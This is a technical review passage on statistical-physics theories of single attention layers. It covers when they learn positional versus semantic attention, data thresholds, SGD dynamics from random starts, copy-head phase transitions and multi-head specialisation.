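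The class means, like the positional encodings, must have a fixed length as d grows, so two tokens stay almost orthogonal and are correlated only in a few directions. But the number of classes can be infinite. Cui notes that such a mixture can produce heavy-tailed tokens, with many more extreme values than a Gaussian, if the classes differ in variance.

The simulation with correlated tokens uses a different construction. Cui and colleagues draw three random vectors u, v and w and set the two tokens to

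(σu + γv)/√(σ + γ) and (σw + γv)/√(σ + γ).

Both tokens contain the hidden vector v, and γ determines how much of it they share. The transition to the semantic solution moved to larger α. Result C.2 does not cover this case, because v correlates the tokens in all d coordinates and makes their dot product grow like d. The result is therefore narrower than Cui and colleagues' statement that their theory extends to arbitrary correlations between tokens.

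A delay is plausible, because attention weights affect the output less when the tokens are alike. If the two tokens were identical, every attention matrix would give the same output. If the tokens keep a variance of 0.25 per entry but have a correlation of one half, an error in the weights adds only half as much to the loss as it does with independent tokens. The target's score difference, which makes its attention vary between sequences, has a variance of about 0.08 instead of 0.19, while the positional encodings stay as far apart as before.

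The simulation does not isolate this effect, though. With the printed formula, each entry of a token has variance (σ² + γ²)/(σ + γ). At σ = 0.5, this is at least 0.41, compared with 0.25 in the standard setting, and a larger variance should by itself help the semantic solution.

### Longer sequences and other distributions

Cui and colleagues simulated the solvable model only with two tokens. Their equations hold for any length L that stays fixed while d grows, but however long the sequence, the student's single weight vector lets positional attention favour only two positions. If the vector gives position i the value aᵢ, the positional score of token i for token j is aᵢaⱼ. A token with a positive value therefore gives most weight to the position with the largest value, and a token with a negative value gives most weight to the position with the smallest.

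Even in a sequence of four tokens, the rule "attend to the previous token" directs attention to three different positions. Separate queries and keys do not help as long as each has only one vector. With two vectors each, the student could place the keys of all positions around a circle and point each query at the correct key. On longer sequences, a student with one vector may therefore fail at a positional task because its rank is too low, however much data it has.

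The equations also allow each position or class to have its own covariance matrix, provided that all these matrices share the same eigenvectors. The formula for the trained weights contains the inverse of a weighted sum of the covariances. When the eigenvectors are shared, this inverse reduces to d separate numbers, one for each direction, and the equations only have to average over them. For example, nouns could vary mostly along one axis and verbs along a perpendicular one, but the reduction would fail if verbs varied mostly along a diagonal between the two. All the simulations used tokens with equal variance in every direction, so they did not test the effect of unequal covariances.

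The Gaussian shape of the data may matter less. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, expect their results for a related attention layer to hold far beyond Gaussian data, and they cite proofs of this kind of universality for other models. If they are right, the learning curve in high dimensions depends on the means and covariances of the inputs and not on their exact distribution. This would justify replacing Gaussian entries with, say, random signs, but we would still need to model how words in a sentence depend on one another.

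### Changes to the layer

Cui and colleagues also ran simulations with three changes to the attention layer. There are no theoretical curves for these runs or for the one with correlated tokens. The dashed line in their phase diagrams shows the threshold predicted for the standard setting, for comparison. They used d = 1,000 (500 for the value matrix) and five repeats per point, compared with 24 in the main experiments, and again started training near a known solution. For the plots against α, the text gives ω = 0.5 but the captions give ω = 0.3.

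| Change | Do equations exist? | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hidden vector in both tokens | Not in Result C.2 | Transition at larger α |
| Separate queries and keys | Yes, in Result C.2 | Transition at somewhat larger α |
| Student with two weight vectors | Yes, in Result 4.2 | Similar transition, but noisier |
| Trained d by d value matrix | No | Transition almost unchanged |

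With separate queries and keys, the student has 2d weights instead of d. In the text, Cui and colleagues report that the transition moves to the right, so it takes slightly more data to reach. In the caption they write that it moves to the left, but add that more samples are needed, which fits only a move to the right. The target uses the same hidden vector for queries and keys, so this student has to learn from data that the two are equal, while the standard student has that equality built in.

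Cui and colleagues also gave the student two weight vectors while the target still had one. They tried three initialisations: both vectors at p₁, both at Q*, and one at each. The mixed initialisation did about as well as the better of the other two. The phase diagram was less clean than for the other changes, and they describe the optimisation as more complex.

If the student has two vectors, their scores add inside the softmax, so one can supply positional scores and the other semantic ones. This combination should do slightly better than the semantic solution. By a rough calculation for ω = 0.3 and unlimited data, its test error is about 0.0001 below the semantic solution's 0.0003. The improvement would hardly show on a plot, since the gap between the positional and semantic solutions is 0.0025. But it suggests that the two mechanisms exclude each other partly because the student has only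 one vector. With more vectors, the best-fitting student might keep some positional attention even after learning the semantic rule.

In the last experiment, a trained d by d value matrix V transforms every token before the average. V has full rank, so the expected extension to low-rank value matrices does not cover it. The extra weights also make the training loss harder to interpret. When α is below one half, the n training sequences contain 2n tokens, which is fewer than d. For almost any attention matrix, the 2n averaged tokens are then linearly independent, so some V maps each of them to its correct output. Unless a penalty limits V, the layer can fit the training set perfectly with either kind of attention. The similar transition line is therefore reassuring mainly at larger α, where V alone cannot fit the training set perfectly.

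### When the rank grows with the dimension

A student with r weight vectors has rd weights, so for fixed r the natural scale for the number of examples is proportional to d. The equations also require a fixed r, because the r by r table of overlaps among the student's weight vectors is a useful summary only if r is small.

Attention heads are wider in practice. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* that the rank of a head's attention weights can grow in proportion to d if the number of heads stays fixed. For instance, in a layer with d = 1,000 and ten heads, each head usually has rank 100.

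The matrix QQᵀ, which determines the scores, can then have about d²/2 free entries, or roughly 500,000 at d = 1,000. At α = 2, the largest value in the 2024 phase diagrams, the training set has 2,000 sequences. Each sequence gives two numbers about the scores, so the student would have 4,000 equations for roughly 500,000 unknowns.

Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, solved this case by letting n grow like d². In an attention-indexed model, the output depends on the tokens only through their pairwise scores, and the matrices that produce the scores can have any rank up to d. For a single softmax layer, Boncoraglio and colleagues used the replica method to find how many examples the best possible learner needs to recover the target exactly:

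n/d² = 2(ρ − ρ²/2)/(L² + L − 2),

where ρ is the rank divided by d and is at most 1. The formula amounts to a count of unknowns and equations. A symmetric matrix of rank ρd has about (ρ − ρ²/2)d² free numbers. A sequence of L tokens has L(L + 1)/2 different scores, and the attention weights determine all of them except for one common shift, since softmax does not change when every score in a row rises by the same amount.

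| Rank at d = 1,000 | Examples needed with two tokens | Examples divided by d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 47,500 | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 250 |

For small ranks, the formula gives half an example per dimension per weight vector. This agrees with the earlier count for the 2024 model, where the number of equations equals the number of unknowns at α = 0.5. Longer sequences reduce the number of examples needed, because a sequence of ten tokens supplies 54 equations instead of two.

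Exact recovery depends on outputs that reveal the attention weights precisely. Boncoraglio and colleagues also studied a target that gives only the position of the highest-scoring token in each row. The best learner's error then shrinks roughly as d²/n but stays above zero at every finite n/d². The noiseless averages in the 2024 model are therefore an idealisation too, and they make the semantic rule much easier to identify.

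High rank also changes the scores. With one vector, a score is the product of two readings, while with many vectors it is a sum of many such products and becomes Gaussian. A token's score with itself is a sum of squares, which are all positive, so it grows faster than its scores with other tokens as vectors are added. With 100 vectors, and scores divided by √100 to keep their spread constant, the self-score is about 2.5 in the standard setting, while the others are about 0.25 in size. Each token would then put over 90% of its weight on itself.

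In the 2024 model, even a purely semantic target puts more weight on the token itself on average, and a positional student can exploit this. The attention-indexed models remove this regularity by subtracting the average self-score. With two tokens and Gaussian scores, the average weight on the token itself is then exactly one half, so a positional student can do no better than attend uniformly.

### Which rank matters

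The 2025 single-head theory of Boncoraglio and colleagues covers a student that minimises a squared error with a ridge penalty, as in the 2024 model. Unlike the best possible learner, this student is not given the distribution from which the target was drawn. They state the result as a claim and sketch a proof. The result relies on the replicon condition, which held numerically in every case they plotted. The predictions matched training with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

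Their main lesson for the 2024 model is that the rank of the target matters more than the rank of the student. The student's scores depend on WWᵀ, where W is its weight matrix. The ridge penalty on W equals the sum of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, so it pushes small eigenvalues to zero. A student whose W has full rank can therefore still learn a low-rank target from a number of examples proportional to d times the target's rank. Training the entries of the score matrix directly, with a penalty on their squares, requires on the order of d² examples. All students above a certain rank reach the same error.

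The scaling n ∝ d may thus still hold for a wide student if the rule it has to learn is simple. For targets with many directions of decreasing strength, Boncoraglio and colleagues found that the student recovers them one after another, strongest first. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−0.75), the excess test error falls like n^(−1/3) with the best regularisation, so ten times as much data roughly halves it. These results assume that the equations hold outside the range of n and d for which they were derived, and their simulations support this assumption. The many small thresholds add up to a smooth curve, and a semantic rule with many parts might likewise appear gradually rather than in one jump.

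The single-head theory uses the same weights for queries and keys, and Boncoraglio and colleagues do not expect separate weights to behave very differently. Their expectation concerns the best fit, while Xu and colleagues found an important difference during training, so they can both be right. With shared weights, stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples starts to align with the target after about d² log d examples, under a mild condition. With separate weights, the average score changes quickly at first, and training starts to align with the target on the same scale only if this fast phase breaks the symmetry of the starting point.

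Xu and colleagues' theory also allows Gaussian tokens that are correlated in every coordinate, like those with the shared hidden vector. But it assumes that no single direction dominates the score matrix, which rules out weights of fixed rank.

None of these analyses includes positional encodings with a competing positional solution. If one added them to a high-rank target, the positional direction would still be a single vector, which the student could probably find from about d examples, while the semantic rule would need about d². The two solutions would then no longer compete at the same scale, and attention could be positional over a much wider range of training set sizes.

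### Fine-tuning with a low-rank update

Fixed rank is realistic in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze the large weight matrices and train only a small low-rank addition. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a two-stage version of this. A single attention layer first learns a high-rank score matrix from a number of examples proportional to d². It then keeps that matrix fixed and learns one additional vector on a new task from a number of examples proportional to d, the same scaling as in the 2024 model.

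If a linear function replaces softmax, the error left by the first stage acts as noise in the second, with a variance proportional to the squared distance between the learned and true score matrices. This adds to any noise in the task itself. Better pre-training therefore reduces the number of fine-tuning examples needed for a given error. With softmax, combining these into one noise level is no longer exact, but it still captures most of the effect. Simulations of the full procedure at d = 150 agreed well with the theory.

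The settings that give the lowest test error can differ from those that best recover the additional vector. When fine-tuning reuses sequences from pre-training, a pre-training stage that memorises its training set leaves almost no noise on those sequences. In one example, alignment with the true vector was best when the pre-training penalty was close to zero, but test error was lowest at a penalty of about 0.3. The overlap θ and the test error improve together at α_c in the 2024 model, but they need not do so in general.

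This theory also has no positional encodings, so it cannot show whether a low-rank update would learn positions before content. It does show that the 2024 scaling describes a situation engineers encounter, even though they train the full model on a different scale.

### What all the variants leave out

No variant of the 2024 model has a second layer, a feed-forward block or a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. None predicts the next token or uses natural text. Cui and colleagues name some of these gaps as limitations and others only as possible extensions:

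| Missing element | How Cui and colleagues treat it |
|---|---|
| Several layers | A limitation |
| Feed-forward block | An extension: a readout network after the attention layer |
| Causal masking | An extension |
| Next-token prediction | Not named, though they suggest masked language modelling |
| Natural text | A limitation: the data are Gaussian, with independent words |

The paper's stated limitations also include the shared low-rank weights, the identity value matrix, the single head and the infinite limit. Another is that analyzing the minima has limited implications for what gradient descent finds.

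Models with several layers also fit into the attention-indexed framework, since their outputs still depend on a finite number of pairwise scores. But the explicit learning curves cover only one layer. With more layers, one has to recover several matrices from noisy observations that mix them, which Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues call an open problem. Troiani and colleagues' theorem covers several layers when the weights have fixed rank, but only for the best possible learner.

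Adding a feed-forward block would break the link between the loss and the attention matrix, because the block could compensate for wrong attention weights. The feed-forward block in the counting transformer probably does this.

With a causal mask, the first token in the two-token model could attend only to itself, so its attention weights would be fixed and the student would have to learn only the second token's. The mask also provides some information about position without any positional encoding, so a student might attend by position even with p = 0.

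With next-token prediction, each example would carry far less information about how the tokens should attend to one another. Each output in the 2024 model reveals the target's attention weights, whereas the next word in a text is a single choice from a vocabulary, often one of several reasonable choices. The values of α_c and α_l therefore cannot be converted into a number of sentences.

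## What training finds from a random start

The equations of Cui and colleagues determine which of the two minima has the lower training loss, but not which one training reaches. In the simulations that tested the equations, gradient descent started near p₁ or Q*, so the starting point determined which minimum it reached. Ordinary training starts with random weights, which have almost no overlap with either vector.

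### Adam from random weights

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues trained students from random weights with the Adam optimiser, at ω = 0.3 and α = 2. The semantic minimum has the lower training loss at this α. They plotted 140 runs, each of 2,500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01.

At d = 100, the runs could end in either the positional or the semantic minimum. At larger d, they reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither. So training did not always find the semantic solution, even with enough data to make it the best fit. Cui and colleagues suggest that a run can get stuck in a different minimum. They do not report how many runs reached each minimum, and some of the runs that reached neither may have needed more than 2,500 epochs.

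The tendency to reach the positional minimum is consistent with the earlier calculation for very small weights, in which the positional direction has the larger initial gain. That calculation is only a plausible explanation, because it assumes unlimited data and Adam rescales the gradient in each coordinate. Cui and colleagues leave open whether any training method would reliably find the lower minimum from a random start.

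### Fresh examples and two overlaps

Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues studied this question in a model closely related to the 2024 one, in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (NeurIPS 2025). Krzakala and Zdeborová worked on both papers.

They study one-pass stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a new random sequence, moves the weights Q slightly down the gradient of the squared error on that sequence, and rescales Q to its original length √d. The student trains on each sequence only once, so it cannot memorise its examples. If the steps are small, the weights follow the gradient of the expected error on fresh data. The parameter α does not apply here because there is no fixed training set.

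As before, the student reads one number from each token. Arnaboldi and colleagues scale the tokens so that the student's and the target's readings each have a standard deviation of 1. With two tokens and opposite encodings of length one, the student's readings have means m and −m, and their correlation with the target's readings is θ. (In the paper, e denotes the positional overlap and m the semantic one.) Because the length of Q is fixed, θ and m fully determine the expected error. They also satisfy θ² + m² ≤ 1, so the error can be plotted as a surface over a disc.

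A random start lies very near the centre of the disc, since both overlaps are about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 at d = 1,000. The error's slope at the centre is exactly zero, because reversing the sign of every reading leaves both attention matrices unchanged, so the error cannot rise in one direction and fall in the opposite one. Training therefore escapes this flat region slowly, then moves much faster towards the edge of the disc, where the student aligns fully with p₁ or Q*.

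### How long the escape takes

How long the escape takes depends on how flat the error is at the centre. To measure this flatness, Arnaboldi and colleagues define the sequence information exponent. They expand the target's output in Hermite polynomials of its readings z₁, z₂ and so on, and the exponent is the lowest total degree of any non-constant term. The non-constant Hermite polynomials begin with z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and they are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian.

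For example, the target z₁z₂ is the product of a degree-one term in each reading, so its exponent is 2. A target whose only term is z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3 has exponent 4. Without positional encodings, the error near the centre changes in proportion to θᵏ, where k is the exponent. If θ starts at 0.03, θ² is about 0.001 and θ⁴ is about 0.000001, so the signal that guides the first steps is far weaker when the exponent is 4.

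| Exponent | Order of the number of examples | At d = 1,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | d log² d | about 48,000 |
| 3 | d² | one million |
| 4 | d³ | one billion |

At exponent 2, the overlap grows exponentially, so it takes time proportional to log d to rise from 1/√d to a sizeable value. The step size must shrink like 1/(d log d) to control the noise from single examples. Dividing the time by the step size gives on the order of d log² d steps. The proof covers a simpler network that applies one function to the sum of all the readings, and relies on a differential equation that earlier work justified. In simulations, softmax attention escaped its random start at the same rate as this network, up to a constant factor.

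Positional encodings can lower the exponent but never raise it, as Arnaboldi and colleagues prove. In one of their examples, the student outputs the sum of the weights that two tokens put on themselves, and the target is

4/3 + (z₁⁴ − 6z₁² + 3) + 2(z₂⁴ − 6z₂² + 3).

The exponent is 4 without positional encodings and 2 with them, so the encodings reduce the number of examples needed to escape the random start from the order of d³ to little more than d.

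Despite this speed-up, a student that has escaped may have learned nothing about the hidden weights. Arnaboldi and colleagues count the escape as complete once the student has a sizeable overlap with either the target or the encodings, so a student that has aligned only with p₁ also counts. They note that training can end in a new local minimum that the encodings created. They also show a case with exponent 4 where the encodings change the surface without speeding up the escape.

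The same theory shows how much a layer gains from sequence data when it uses one weight vector for every position. With a target that sums z² − 1 over all L tokens, this layer escapes its random start about L² times sooner than a network with separate weights for each position, although it has only L times fewer weights. Simulations at d = 1,000 confirmed the factor of L². But sharing weights can make learning impossible. With the target z₁² − z₂², the signals from the two positions cancel, and the overlap of the shared vector never grows.

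### Six kinds of outcome

Arnaboldi and colleagues then turn to a mixed target like that of 2024. Its attention matrix is

(1 − ω) softmax(x Q* Q*ᵀ xᵀ) + ω softmax(C),

where C is a two-by-two table with a² on the diagonal and −a² off it. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the positional part favours the token itself. At a = 1, each token puts 0.88 of its weight on itself in this part, and at a = 0.45 it puts 0.6, as in the standard matrix A of 2024. The student's output is its attention matrix, without the final averaging of tokens. This hardly changes the problem, since the 2024 loss also reduces to the difference between two attention matrices.

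The exponent is 2 for this target, so the escape costs slightly more than d steps. (Arnaboldi and colleagues give d log d here and d log² d in their general theorem.) Where training ends then depends on ω and a, and their phase diagram has six regions:

| Minima of the expected error | Steepest way down from the start | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic only | Semantic | Semantic minimum |
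| Semantic only | Positional | Semantic minimum, after a long detour |
| Both, semantic lower | Semantic | Semantic minimum |
| Both, semantic lower | Positional | Positional minimum, which is the worse one |
| Both, positional lower | Positional | Positional minimum |
| Positional only | Positional | Positional minimum |

At a = 1, a purely semantic target (ω = 0) belongs to the first row and a purely positional one (ω = 1) to the last. In the second row, the weights first move towards p₁, almost stop in a flat stretch near it, and then turn towards Q*. Training fails to find the best solution only in the fourth row, where it ends in the positional minimum although the semantic one is lower. The diagram has no region with the opposite error.

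### The case ω = 0.67

Arnaboldi and colleagues illustrate the failure with a = 1 and ω = 0.67. Averaging the squared error over the Gaussian readings shows how it happens. Each gain in this table is the initial fall in the error per unit of squared overlap, and all values are averages per entry of the attention matrix.

| ω (at a = 1) | Gain towards p₁ | Gain towards Q* | Error at p₁ | Error at Q* |
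|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.023 |
| 0.67 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.059 |

At ω = 0.67, a student that reaches Q* has the lower error, but from the starting point the loss falls more steeply towards p₁. Training follows the local slope, so the weights move to the positional minimum and stay there.

The two gains are equal at ω of about 0.64, where Arnaboldi and colleagues also predict that training switches from the semantic to the positional minimum. By the same calculation, the two minima have equal error at ω of about 0.74. Between these values, training from a random start typically ends in the minimum with the higher error, even with unlimited data.

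To test the prediction, they ran stochastic gradient descent 64 times with d = 1,000 at a range of values of ω, each time with new starting weights and new data, and recorded how often it reached the semantic minimum. This share fell from high to low around 0.64, as predicted, but gradually. At ω = 0.67, most runs ended in the positional minimum and some in the semantic one. (In one caption, Arnaboldi and colleagues write that most runs fall into "the semantic local minimum". The semantic minimum is the global one here, so they must mean the positional one, as their text and appendix confirm.)

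The transition was even smoother at d = 100, averaged over 25 runs, and Arnaboldi and colleagues expect a sharp step at infinite d. They attribute the smoothness to the small-step approximation, which is less accurate at small d. The random start should also blur the transition. At ω = 0.67, the positional overlap grows only about 1.2 times as fast as the semantic one, so the semantic overlap grows about sixteenfold while the positional overlap grows thirtyfold, from 0.03 to nearly 1. A run that starts with twice as much semantic as positional overlap can therefore still end in the semantic minimum, and by this estimate about three runs in ten do.

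Increasing d helps only slowly, because the faster direction gains its lead during the escape, and the escape time grows only like log d. By the same estimate, almost one run in five still ends at the semantic minimum when d = 1,000,000. The step that theory predicts at infinite d would therefore be hard to see in any network of realistic size.

### Why the start matters

These values of ω don't carry over to the 2024 model, because the weights here have a fixed length. A random student here puts about 0.65 of each token's weight on the token itself, on average, since a token's score with itself is never negative. Moving towards p₁ raises this figure, which lowers the error at the start only if the target's average exceeds about 0.74. No value of ω makes the target's average that high when a is below about 0.73. The standard matrix of 2024 corresponds to a = 0.45, so a random student here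 would never move towards the positional encoding.

In the 2024 model, the length of Q is not fixed. A student that starts with weights close to zero attends to all tokens almost equally, so the same matrix does pull it towards the positional encoding. The initial size of the weights can therefore determine which mechanism training finds, even when the target and the minima are the same.

The escape time may also help explain why some Adam runs reached neither minimum. One-pass training needs a number of examples that grows slightly faster than d, whereas α = 2 means 2d examples, so a fixed α provides a smaller share of the required number as d increases. The comparison is loose because Adam went through the same sequences 2,500 times and could extract more from each than a single pass does.

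When the attention weights have high rank, training also depends on how the score matrix is parameterized. Xu and colleagues show that, with on the order of d² log d examples, training the matrix's entries directly can leave it stuck in its uninformative starting state, while training W in the factored form WWᵀ escapes that state. In their model, the expected error still depends on a few averages, but no finite set of averages is enough to follow the training, whereas θ and m are enough here. A truncated set gives a good approximation, with an error that shrinks exponentially as one adds terms. For layers with several heads, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) likewise uses a few overlaps to follow training from a random start.

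### A target without a transition

In both mixed targets, the positional part stands outside the softmax that contains Q*. Arnaboldi and colleagues also describe a target with a single softmax and positional encodings inside it:

y = softmax((x + p) Q* Q*ᵀ (x + p)ᵀ).

The target's hidden weights Q* combine a semantic direction and the positional encoding in the proportions √(1 − ω²) and ω. At ω = 0.6, the proportions are 0.8 and 0.6. The target is again purely semantic at ω = 0 and purely positional at ω = 1.

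The paper states that for this target the global minimum moves smoothly from semantic to positional as ω increases, with no transition. It gives no experiments and leaves the details for future work, but the result is easy to explain if the student has the same encodings as the target, because setting Q equal to Q* then reproduces the target exactly at every ω. The best student has a semantic overlap of √(1 − ω²) and a positional overlap of ω, so it moves along the edge of the disc from the semantic mechanism to the positional one as ω increases.

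The sharp competition in the 2024 model thus depends on Cui and colleagues' choice of target, a sum that the student cannot represent. If attention in a natural task combines position and content in the same scores, the best fit may use both at once.

The threshold in the amount of data, α_c, might remain even so, because the smooth path concerns changes in ω with unlimited data, while α_c concerns the best fit to a limited training set. With few examples, a student might fit the positional part first and learn the semantic part later, gradually or in a jump.

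However, the two pure solutions from 2024 would probably no longer exist. The solution with θ = 0 depends on the sign symmetry of the target's readings, and encodings inside the softmax break that symmetry by giving the readings a fixed positional part. For ω strictly between 0 and 1, training would then generally move a positional student towards the semantic direction too, so any jump would have to be from one mixture to another.

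### Data, training time and the target

For their 2024 result, Cui and colleagues compared the best fits to training sets of different sizes. The students below and above α_c are different networks, and neither has to change its mechanism during training. Press accounts in July 2025 instead described the result as a switch during training, in which a network begins by attending to positions and changes to meaning once it has trained for long enough.

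Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

| Quantity | In the 2024 study | In the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training sequences | Fixed within each run, varied between runs through α | Unlimited: every step uses a new one |
| Training time | 5,000 epochs in the main simulations | Until the weights settle in a minimum |
| Positionality ω | Fixed within each run, varied between runs | Fixed within each run, varied between runs |

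Training for more epochs on a fixed training set does not change α or the ranking of the minima. A student that has settled in the positional minimum stays there, even if α is above α_c. Enlarging the training set partway through training would not necessarily move the student out, because the positional minimum still exists above α_c, at least in the range that Cui and colleagues simulated.

In one-pass training, the number of steps equals the number of examples, which makes it easier to confuse training time with the amount of data. But the loss surface stays the same throughout, so no threshold like α_c can occur during training. The switch at ω = 0.64 appears when the target changes from one experiment to the next.

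Attention can still change its mechanism during training. In the detour in the second row of the phase diagram, for example, the student first approaches p₁ and later turns to Q*. This happens where the positional minimum does not exist, so the student does not stay near p₁ permanently.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) documents a shift in attention during the training of a transformer that learns variable assignment and then, from step 1,500, addition. Attention first concentrates on syntactic tokens such as "LET" and "=". Later, the tokens that hold the operands receive more attention, and accuracy rises quickly at the same point. This shift resembles the press accounts much more closely than the 2024 result does, but it is not a switch from position to content. An equals sign is part of a sequence's content, so a layer that attends to it may already be using semantic attention. The training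 data also change at step 1,500, and the experiment does not compare data sets of different sizes, so it cannot locate a threshold in the amount of data.

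## Data thresholds in later models of attention and in BERT

The threshold α_c comes from a model whose target makes positional and semantic attention compete. Two studies from 2026 found data thresholds on other tasks. The first found a jump, and the second found continuous transitions and also trained small language models on real text.

### A head that copies the previous token

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to output, at every position, the token just before it. They treated the sequence as a ring, so the first position outputs the last token. The solution is a copy head, which puts each token's attention weight on its predecessor. In language models, a copy head is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer circuit that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the circuit predicts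 B when A appears again. The copy head adds to each token a record of the one before it, and the second layer uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier A.

Lavie and colleagues calculate the best attention matrix with a Bayesian method. They assume a Gaussian prior over all the weights and Gaussian noise in the correct outputs. Integrating over the weights yields the probability of each attention matrix given the training data. The most probable matrix minimises a function called the action. One part of the action rises as the matrix becomes less likely under the prior, and the other falls as the fit improves. In the limit they study, this minimum also corresponds to the minimum of a training loss with a ridge penalty.

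The task treats all positions alike, so they consider only mixtures of uniform attention and copying. Softmax makes each row sum to one, which leaves a single order parameter. It is equivalent to w, the weight that each token puts on its predecessor. Uniform attention has w = 1/L, and perfect copying has w = 1. The prior cost is proportional to

ln²[(L − 1)w/(1 − w)],

the square of the gap between the predecessor's score and the other scores. With 25 tokens, the gap is zero at w = 0.04, about 1.8 at w = 0.2 and about 3.2 at w = 0.5.

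The fit improves slowly near uniform attention, where the other tokens still obscure the right one, then faster at intermediate weights, and then levels off. A small step towards copying may therefore add more penalty than it improves the fit, even when a larger step has a net benefit. This produces two minima, one near uniform attention and one with a clear copy pattern. More data give the fit more weight, and at about 300 sequences (with L = 25 and a vocabulary of 5) the copying minimum becomes the lower one. The transition is first-order, like the one at α_c.

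Copying is still imperfect just after the jump and improves with more data. Calculated from the formula for the action with both prior strengths set to one, w rises from about 6% to about 18% at the transition and reaches about 36% at 800 sequences. The same setting reproduces the paper's numbers for linear attention. The plotted attention matrices agree with the calculation, since the copy pattern first appears at 300 sequences and is much sharper at 800.

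### What sets the number of sequences

For long sequences, the critical number grows like L ln² L. The factor of ln² L arises because, under softmax, the predecessor needs a score advantage of order ln L to stand out among L tokens, and the prior penalty grows as the square of this advantage. The factor of L arises because the layer has to create such an advantage at each of the L positions. Lavie and colleagues let the assumed noise grow with L, so the benefit from one sequence stays about the same.

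The dimension d does not appear in this formula. The simulations used d = 10,000, so 300 sequences correspond to α = 0.03. So few sequences are enough because the layer has to distinguish only 30 vectors, one for each of the five tokens and 25 positions, whereas every token in the 2024 model is a new random vector.

The theory also replaces the training set with an average over all possible sequences, an approximation that requires strong regularisation. The number of sequences then matters only relative to the assumed noise level, so doubling both leaves the best matrix unchanged. The threshold is the point where the benefit of copying outweighs the penalty from the prior. In the standard setting of 2024, by contrast, the main obstacle to the semantic solution appears to be the noise of a finite training set.

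### Linear attention on the same task

To see what softmax contributes, Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with linear attention, which here uses the scores divided by L as weights. Its rows need not sum to one, so uniform attention and copying have separate order parameters. Both are zero when there are very few sequences. Uniform attention sets in continuously at about 23 sequences, and copying grows from about 322 on, quickly but smoothly. (The paper also places the first transition at about 100 sequences, but only 23 fits its formulas.)

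They call the second change a crossover, meaning a rapid change without a singularity. Reversing the signs of both order parameters leaves the action unchanged. The first transition already breaks this symmetry, so the second change has none left to break.

The crossover point grows like L^1.5 times the square root of the vocabulary size, so softmax needs less data on very long sequences. At L = 25 the two numbers are almost equal.

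Lavie and colleagues conclude that the type of transition determines whether a new ability can be predicted. Fluctuations in the order parameter grow near a continuous transition, but no such signal precedes a jump. This applies to an observer who can only measure trained models. Someone who knows the task and the prior can use the formula to predict where the jump occurs.

Lavie and colleagues used Adam to train ten networks from random weights for each of 14 training set sizes from 1 to 800. All the runs with softmax attention reached the global minimum. Some runs with linear attention stopped at a higher loss, and they left these out of the Adam results.

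The success with softmax hardly tests whether training can get trapped in the wrong minimum, as runs from random weights often did in the 2024 model. The same calculation from the action suggests that both minima exist only between about 265 and 295 sequences. Of the sizes tried, only 275 lies in this range, and there the two minima are almost level. The samples from the Bayesian distribution are not an independent check, because each run of the noisy gradient descent that produced them started where Adam had stopped.

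### Several heads and one informative token

Catteau and colleagues studied an attention layer with several heads on a variant of single-location regression, the task of finding one informative token among noise. The layer has to output the informative token itself, which is shifted along one or more hidden directions, called features, that are the same in every sequence. The layer has no positional encodings, so it can find the token only by its content.

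Each head scores the tokens with one weight vector, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. The equations are of the same type as those of 2024, but the numbers θ, q and V become small tables because each head has its own overlap with each feature and the heads also overlap with one another.

The first version of the task has two features and two heads. The shift along one feature is the same in every sequence, while the shift along the other changes sign at random. Below a threshold in α, both heads have the same overlaps and use only the feature with the constant shift. If both had the same nonzero overlap with the other feature, they would do better on half of the sequences and worse on the rest. Above the threshold, the heads specialise. Their overlaps with that feature have opposite signs, so each head suits one sign of the shift.

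This transition is continuous, like the specialisation of a committee machine with two hidden units. The overlaps with the flipping feature grow from zero, and the test error has a kink but no jump.

With a weak ridge penalty, the heads can also differ without having learnt anything useful. Catteau and colleagues found a range of α in which the two weight vectors separate only in directions unrelated to either feature. Each head fits different chance patterns in the training set, and neither overlaps with the flipping feature. Specialisation then starts at a larger α. If two heads in a real transformer attend differently, that therefore does not show that the difference helps on new data. Catteau and colleagues located the borders of this phase by testing when a solution becomes unstable to small changes, a test that would miss a jump to a distant solution.

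### A cascade of thresholds

In the second version, the shift along every feature varies randomly around zero, and some features vary more than others. No feature is constant, so the layer cannot find the token until its heads specialise. With few examples, it learns nothing useful, and its test error rises at first as it fits noise. With more examples, it recovers the features one at a time, strongest first, with a continuous transition for each. Boncoraglio and colleagues had found the same order in a single wide head.

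Catteau and colleagues also calculated when the best possible learner begins to recover a feature. If the shift along the feature has variance ν, this happens at α = 1/ν², so a feature with half the variance needs four times as much data. In their main example the variances are 5 and 4, so the thresholds are 0.04 and about 0.06. The trained attention layer needs more data than the best learner for both features, since it minimises a loss and does not use the known distribution of the data.

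Training from random weights reached the predicted global minima in the settings tested, even with any accidental overlap between the initial weights and the features removed. The experiments used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, with ten runs per setting and d between 2,000 and 6,000. A continuous transition helps because the old solution stops being a minimum at the threshold and can no longer trap the training.

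### From the amount of data to training time

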